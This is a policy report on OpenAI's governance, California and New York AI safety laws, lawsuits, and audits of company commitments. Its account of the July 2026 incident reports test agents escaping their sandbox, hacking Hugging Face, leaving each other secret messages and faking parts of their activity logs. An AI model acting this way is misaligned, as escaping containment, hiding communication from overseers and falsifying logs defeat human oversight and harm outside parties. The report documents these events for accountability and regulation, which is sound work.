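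Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to the news reports, and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Bonta wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. If that figure is exact, his office started months before the press learned of the plan.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributed this to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, largely agreed, writing in 2026 that the attorneys general's engagement had helped strengthen its governance. OpenAI had published the opposite plan only four months earlier, so it is very unlikely to have intended this all along. Few changes in these years have better evidence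 of an outside cause. The campaigners' share of the credit is harder to judge, because they worked mainly by writing to the two officials.

### The conditions of October 2025

Both attorneys general let the revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI had accepted a list of conditions. The agreement that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with the company and Delaware's parallel statement set these rules on safety:

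1. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders, or any other interest.
2. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
3. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
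4. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
5. Within one year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, counting the chair, must be off the company's board.
6. The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

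California also secured meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior executives every quarter. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and it pays for any experts the state hires to examine the change.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). For the committee, then, the attorneys general mostly prevented a loss. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with both the original structure and the abandoned plan:

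| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the whole business | Nothing | Safety decisions and the choice of the company's directors |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The nonprofit has no special right |
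| What is the nonprofit's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The campaign called this a substantial improvement on the plan and a step down from the original. Obsolete described the loss of the profit caps as still enormous. The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, so investors had little reason to fight for their removal unless they thought that might happen. Obsolete also reported that legal experts had consistently told its author that OpenAI should have had to prove the change would advance its mission. The attorneys general are elected officials, and OpenAI's executives had indicated that the company might leave California. The first clause of California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

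The rule about considering only the mission is the strongest of the conditions, but it has two gaps. First, neither agreement defines a safety and security question, so lobbying against a safety law might not count as one, although commercial interests and the mission could easily conflict there. Second, the rule bars directors from considering shareholders' profits, but a director who sincerely thinks that people are safer when powerful AI is widely available could still vote for a risky release without breaking it.

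The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because its right to more shares pays off only if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the deal closed, all of the nonprofit's nine directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, objected that this undermined the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. If the company's board made a reckless decision, almost the same people would decide whether to dismiss its members. Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors might be more likely to remove a director for putting the mission first too often than the nonprofit would be to remove one for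 carelessness.

OpenAI defended the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Two separate boards can obstruct each other, and in 2023 a board with little connection to the company's investors fired the chief executive but could not keep him out. Todor Markov, the former researcher who had criticised Altman in court, offered a better defence. He pointed out that the nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to the mission whichever other board they sit on, so the attorneys general can act if the directors neglect that duty.

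Markov's reply is strongest on safety questions, where directors have the same duty on both boards and the overlap should matter less. But that duty restrains directors only if someone is likely to find out when they breach it. The attorneys general depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them, and the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the annual training that teaches shared directors to keep their two roles apart.

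OpenAI took most of the year to meet the fifth condition. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. They run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. In early September, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that ten months had passed without a second director who served only the nonprofit.

On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4. He was still a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He agreed to stay out of all model evaluations there and anything to do with OpenAI.

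Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's wording, which asks for two directors who are not on the company's board. California's is less clear. It requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, one of the existing eight should have left the company's board, and OpenAI's own description of the plan did mention a director who would "transition" to the nonprofit alone. If it means a director in office at the end of the year, Christiano counts. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which gave the company poor marks that autumn, accepted that he "just barely" met the requirement.

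Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board, one more than when the attorneys general signed. The committee has changed more. If its other members are the same as in 2025, two of its five members are now independent of the company's board. One of them, Christiano (2026), wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

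### What outsiders can see of the committee's decisions

Outsiders can verify very little of what OpenAI's safety committee does. The resolution that defines its authority and the contract that gives it an approval right are not public, although California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract. When the Associated Press asked Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

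Kolter answered under oath some months later, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. But nobody has said which models it delayed, for how long or why. His words could equally describe a two-day delay to finish a report or a two-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

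The clearest public case of a release held back for safety came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Neither report mentions the committee, so management may have made the decision alone, or the committee may have insisted on it privately. The decision came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure over safety, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves under less scrutiny.

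The committee's hardest challenge so far arose from testing rather than a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later.

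The committee's authority covers model development as well as release, so it could presumably have intervened. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The briefings OpenAI described in 2024 centred on launches. A committee relying on them could easily miss a danger that arises months before a launch, in a test that engineers decide to keep running.

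The chair's right to see what the company's directors see doesn't solve this either, because the chair would learn little if the directors were as badly informed as they were in 2023.

The committee could investigate more independently if it had its own staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit has staff overseeing the company, although it has hired people to give away money. The nonprofit appears to have the power to fix this. Under California's agreement, the company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. However, nine of the board's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company, so they would be making demands of a company they help direct.

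Some employees treat the committee as the place to take a complaint. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired addressed their open letter to the committee (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

### The verdict in Musk's case and California's lawsuit

Musk had asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and direct $150 billion in damages to charity. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had sued after the three-year limit. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question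 of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI won the case without a court finding its restructuring lawful. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on Musk's main claims, so it remains undecided whether OpenAI's early promises created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman broke it or unjustly enriched themselves.

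The verdict left the attorneys general as the main people able to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. That month a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen his agreement and examine whether the nonprofit's board could provide independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project, one of whose directors spoke for the coalition. The agreement leaves Bonta room to act, because it states that he relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserves all his rights. It sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

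Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and issued a subpoena at the end of the month. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards since the incident (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta's office wrote in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

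According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the case relies on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and on the charge that OpenAI created a public nuisance. In 2025, Bonta relied instead on charity law, under which he would probably have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duty. He can now pursue the company over its conduct and its public statements. He still has to prove that the attack was, as he puts it, "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and has promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them.

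Bonta's office also said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. In the 2025 agreement, the company had promised to give the office timely information about its operations. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to answer questions, which could include when the Safety and Security Committee first learned that the models were getting out.

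## The California bill of 2024 and the laws that followed it

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on general laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. Two years earlier, its legislature had passed a bill meant specifically for companies like OpenAI. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. That August, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

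Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A company that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for the result if it used a further 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

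The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that committed crimes with little human supervision. It also covered other harms of similar gravity.

Before it began training a covered model, a developer had to:

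1. protect the model from theft and misuse, even by sophisticated attackers
2. be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control
3. write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it
4. publish a redacted version of the protocol and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out as written

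The bill required a developer to assess a model before release and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

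The companies had already promised versions of most of this to the White House or in Seoul. Under SB 1047, each company could still have written its own protocol, but the law would have required the company to follow it. A weak protocol would have given little protection, because the law also required reasonable care. In judging that care, a court could have considered the quality of the protocol and whether the company had followed it. The court could also have compared the protocol with those of developers of similar models, so one careful developer could have raised the standard for its competitors.

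The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation without waiting for a disaster, but a fine was possible only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

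Employees could report a violation to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm when their employer had broken no law. OpenAI's staff had complained in June that existing whistleblower protections left out such reports. The bill also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. It covered reports to officials but not public criticism, so it would have given the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter only part of what they wanted.

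### Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers

Anthropic wrote to Wiener on 23 July 2024, offering to support the bill if he amended it. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. It preferred to let companies write their own protocols and to hold the companies liable if a catastrophe followed.

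In August, Wiener gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. He restricted the fines, let courts consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, dropped a rule on how companies priced computing power, and replaced a planned new regulator with a nine-member board that would approve changes to the thresholds. He kept a rule that Anthropic had wanted to remove, requiring data centres to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Some amendments made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits from 2028, and the final text brought them forward to 2026.

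On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. He especially valued the requirement that companies adopt a protocol and be honest about it. He wrote that some developers had no such policy, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped them from making misleading statements about their tests.

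OpenAI opposed the bill that same week. Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that national security rules should be federal. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, and that leaving California would not help a company that still wanted customers there. His second point rebuts much of the threat to leave. OpenAI had a better case on federal rules, since national agencies know more about weapons than any state does. It had also endorsed a Senate bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but Congress had not passed it.

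William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, wrote a public reply on 22 August. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. The company could consistently want rules from Congress and not from a state, but SB 1047 was milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023. It required no licence and let each developer design its own tests, so it is hard to see why it would have driven engineers out of California.

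Google, Meta, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Their most serious objection concerned open models. A developer's duties extended to unmodified copies of its model and to copies that other people had combined with other software, and a company that publishes its weights cannot supervise either kind. The shutdown rule exempted copies outside the developer's control, and the bill did not count harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Even so, Meta would have had to judge before each release what strangers might do with its model. Wiener could not have removed that burden without exempting open models from the bill's central rule.

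Geoffrey Hinton, fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also supported it. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign. They wrote that their companies could feasibly test the most powerful models for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place. Some worked for companies that were lobbying against the bill, and they knew better than most people how much work the tests would take.

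### Polls for and against

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, the pro-regulation group behind the 72% figure of 2023, polled Californians about the bill three times. Support rose from 59% in early July to 70% in late August, when 13% were opposed. The institute told respondents that companies would have to test advanced AI for safety, and would be liable if a model caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions, but it did not mention any cost. In a poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored the bill, 77% supported requiring companies to test their models for safety risks, a principle that few people would reject.

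A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out the orders of bureaucrats. It added that some people expected companies to leave the state. The claim about small start-ups was misleading because the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million adapting one.

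Most respondents probably knew nothing about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them. The institute's description was incomplete, but the Chamber's was wrong about who would pay, so the institute's result better reflects what people thought of the actual bill. The polls can't show how many respondents would have thought less of the governor for vetoing it.

### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) raised two main objections. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

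Wiener, in a reply quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, noted that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both objections could be right if the bill was badly targeted. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails, so its main use is a poor guide to this kind of risk.

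Newsom disagreed with the industry's claim that states should not regulate AI safety. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, that safety protocols must be adopted, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked experts to recommend guardrails. One of them was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had publicly opposed the bill.

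### After the November 2024 election

In January 2025 Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. A week later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed American investors with a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. In February, at the Paris summit that followed those at Bletchley Park and Seoul, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June.

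Pew's measure of public concern about AI barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but so few voters based their choice on AI that politicians could drop the subject with little risk of losing votes.

Newsom's experts published their final report on 17 June 2025, recommending an approach they called "trust, but verify", and Wiener's office drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. A California Legislature analysis described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". OpenAI lobbied against it. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic endorsed it in September, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that the technology would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

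SB 53 does not answer Newsom's first objection of 2024. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and places most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, so it targets the largest developers even more narrowly. It omits the audits, the shutdown requirement and the rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Companies had fought those provisions, and removing them probably did more to win his signature than any change in the bill's scope.

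### Three laws built on company frameworks

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, it resembled SB 1047, with a $100 million training-cost threshold and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new version closely follows SB 53. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

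The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

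| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Safety chapter of the EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, released or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
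| What they must publish | A safety framework, the reasons for any major change to it, and a report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail"; they also file a statement of ownership with the state | Summaries of their framework and model reports where needed; the full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
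| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage the risk of serious incidents; an anonymous channel at large developers | None in the Act | A promise not to retaliate and a yearly notice to staff; EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
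| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The fines in the two American laws are small for companies of this size. A developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a violation of SB 53.

The California and New York laws and the European code all took their main requirement, a written safety framework, from the companies. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains nearly the same sentence. Both laws require a company to describe its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects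 unreleased weights, and then to follow what it has written. Neither law sets the thresholds or forbids a release. Signatories of the European code also set their own limits, but they agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own safety commitments, which has the awkward side effect of putting companies that make precise commitments at greater risk of a fine than those that promise little. The law also lets a company change its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This ban applies even if the statement didn't mislead a customer or an investor, whereas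 the older laws were difficult to apply in such cases.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is strong but covers few people. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway (California Legislature). As in SB 1047, the employee does not need to show that anyone broke a law. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices that the company's models are easy to steal may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

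### The first accusation and the first large incident

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

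OpenAI admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test of a model's ability to work independently and relying on substitutes. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". OpenAI could easily have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 was publicly known by December 2026.

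A larger gap in SB 53 emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI apparently had no duty under the law to tell the state. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules. Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Wiener's office had listed "loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report, but in the law Newsom signed, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

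One part of the definition might still have applied. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that this exception covered OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but the agents also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR's investigation, reported by Mission Local. The state could argue that the test was not designed to provoke that deception. OpenAI could answer that the attack came nowhere near a catastrophe.

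Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text largely supports him. It would have required companies to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk did not apply to internal testing, so the state would have needed to show that OpenAI had neglected its duty to secure the model or follow its protocol. RAISE would not have filled the gap left by SB 53, since it uses the same definitions.

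Reports under SB 53 are also confidential. The state's first summary, with names removed, is due in January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many incidents companies have reported.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen the law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about small companies a year earlier, when it opposed state rules. OpenAI's own cybersecurity incidents are the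 obvious explanation for its change of mind, because it was already paying for such safeguards and its competitors might not be.

Newsom also returned to ideas from the bill he had vetoed. On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Nine days later he asked experts to study placing auditors inside AI companies, a government-verified "kill switch", and reports on any loss of control (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In May, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes had introduced a bill to set minimum standards for company frameworks. Another of his Senate bills deals with outside verification that companies follow them.

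### Congress, the president and the states

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to use federal broadband money to pressure states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing while telling the states to do nothing either, and suggested SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

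In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and in September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one to require federal testing of the most advanced models. Neither had become law by the end of that year. After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general wrote to Congress urging it to immediately regulate large models and their developers (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

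Some of the pressure now came from the president's own party. In a letter of 3 August published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect its whistleblowers, and stop testing how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could run such tests safely. Pausing the tests would have prevented a repeat of the attack, but OpenAI also needs them to find out whether a model has reached the cybersecurity threshold in its framework. The letter cited consumer-protection and data-privacy law. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

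When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI complained that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). By then, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

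Trump resisted calls to slow AI development. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls" (CBS News). The accord is voluntary, like the promises Biden announced in July 2023, though this time Meta's chief executive signed in person.

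## How far companies kept their promises

The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments it collected in 2023, so academics, nonprofits and reporters monitored them instead. Some asked the companies directly. MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories for the first anniversary, and all but Inflection replied. The magazine found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. The Brennan Center, which is part of New York University, asked Amazon in December 2024 to describe its progress and published the correspondence (Brennan Center, 2025).

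A company that replies to such a letter is reporting on itself. Wang and colleagues also relied on what companies said about themselves, but they applied the same test to all 16 signatories.

### From the White House text to a score

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, which produced 480 scores. They counted only material that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363, about three-quarters. All four discussed the rest until they agreed.

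The companies' average score was 53%. (The paper's results section gives 53.3%, and its abstracts give figures from 52% to 54%.) OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

One indicator comes from the commitment on model weights, in which companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. A company scored a point if it showed that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. Nvidia sells related services to customers but does not clearly disclose that it uses them itself, so it did not get the point.

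OpenAI also got a zero. Wang and colleagues' scoring notes cite an article about OpenAI hiring someone to investigate its own employees, which suggests that the company was at least building a programme. But press reports did not count, and OpenAI had published nothing suitable itself, so the zero does not show that it broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting.

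A point can also overstate how well a company kept its promise. OpenAI earned one for limiting access to its weights, based on its own description of an internal access system. But in September 2024, before OpenAI gave that description, William Saunders had told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's controls. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by the time it described the system, but the scoring method could not test that.

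The average score for the whole commitment on weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The results section also gives 22.9%, and the difference almost certainly comes from Palantir, which received all three points in the detailed scores because it was not thought to develop frontier models. Companies have a better excuse for withholding information here than elsewhere, since a detailed account of their security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

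Default points also explain why watermarking had the highest average score, at 92%. A company that made no audio or images received full marks for watermarking. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way.

The researchers scored each company on the model they judged to be its flagship. For Microsoft this was Phi-4, a small model, and the company lost a point for not publishing safety evaluations of it. But the commitments Microsoft signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, which Phi-4 probably was not.

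Some companies gave themselves more credit than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted only information sharing that went beyond public disclosure, but they gave Meta the point because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. It also received no point for its 19 internal red-teaming exercises, because it had not shown that they covered the dangers named in the commitments.

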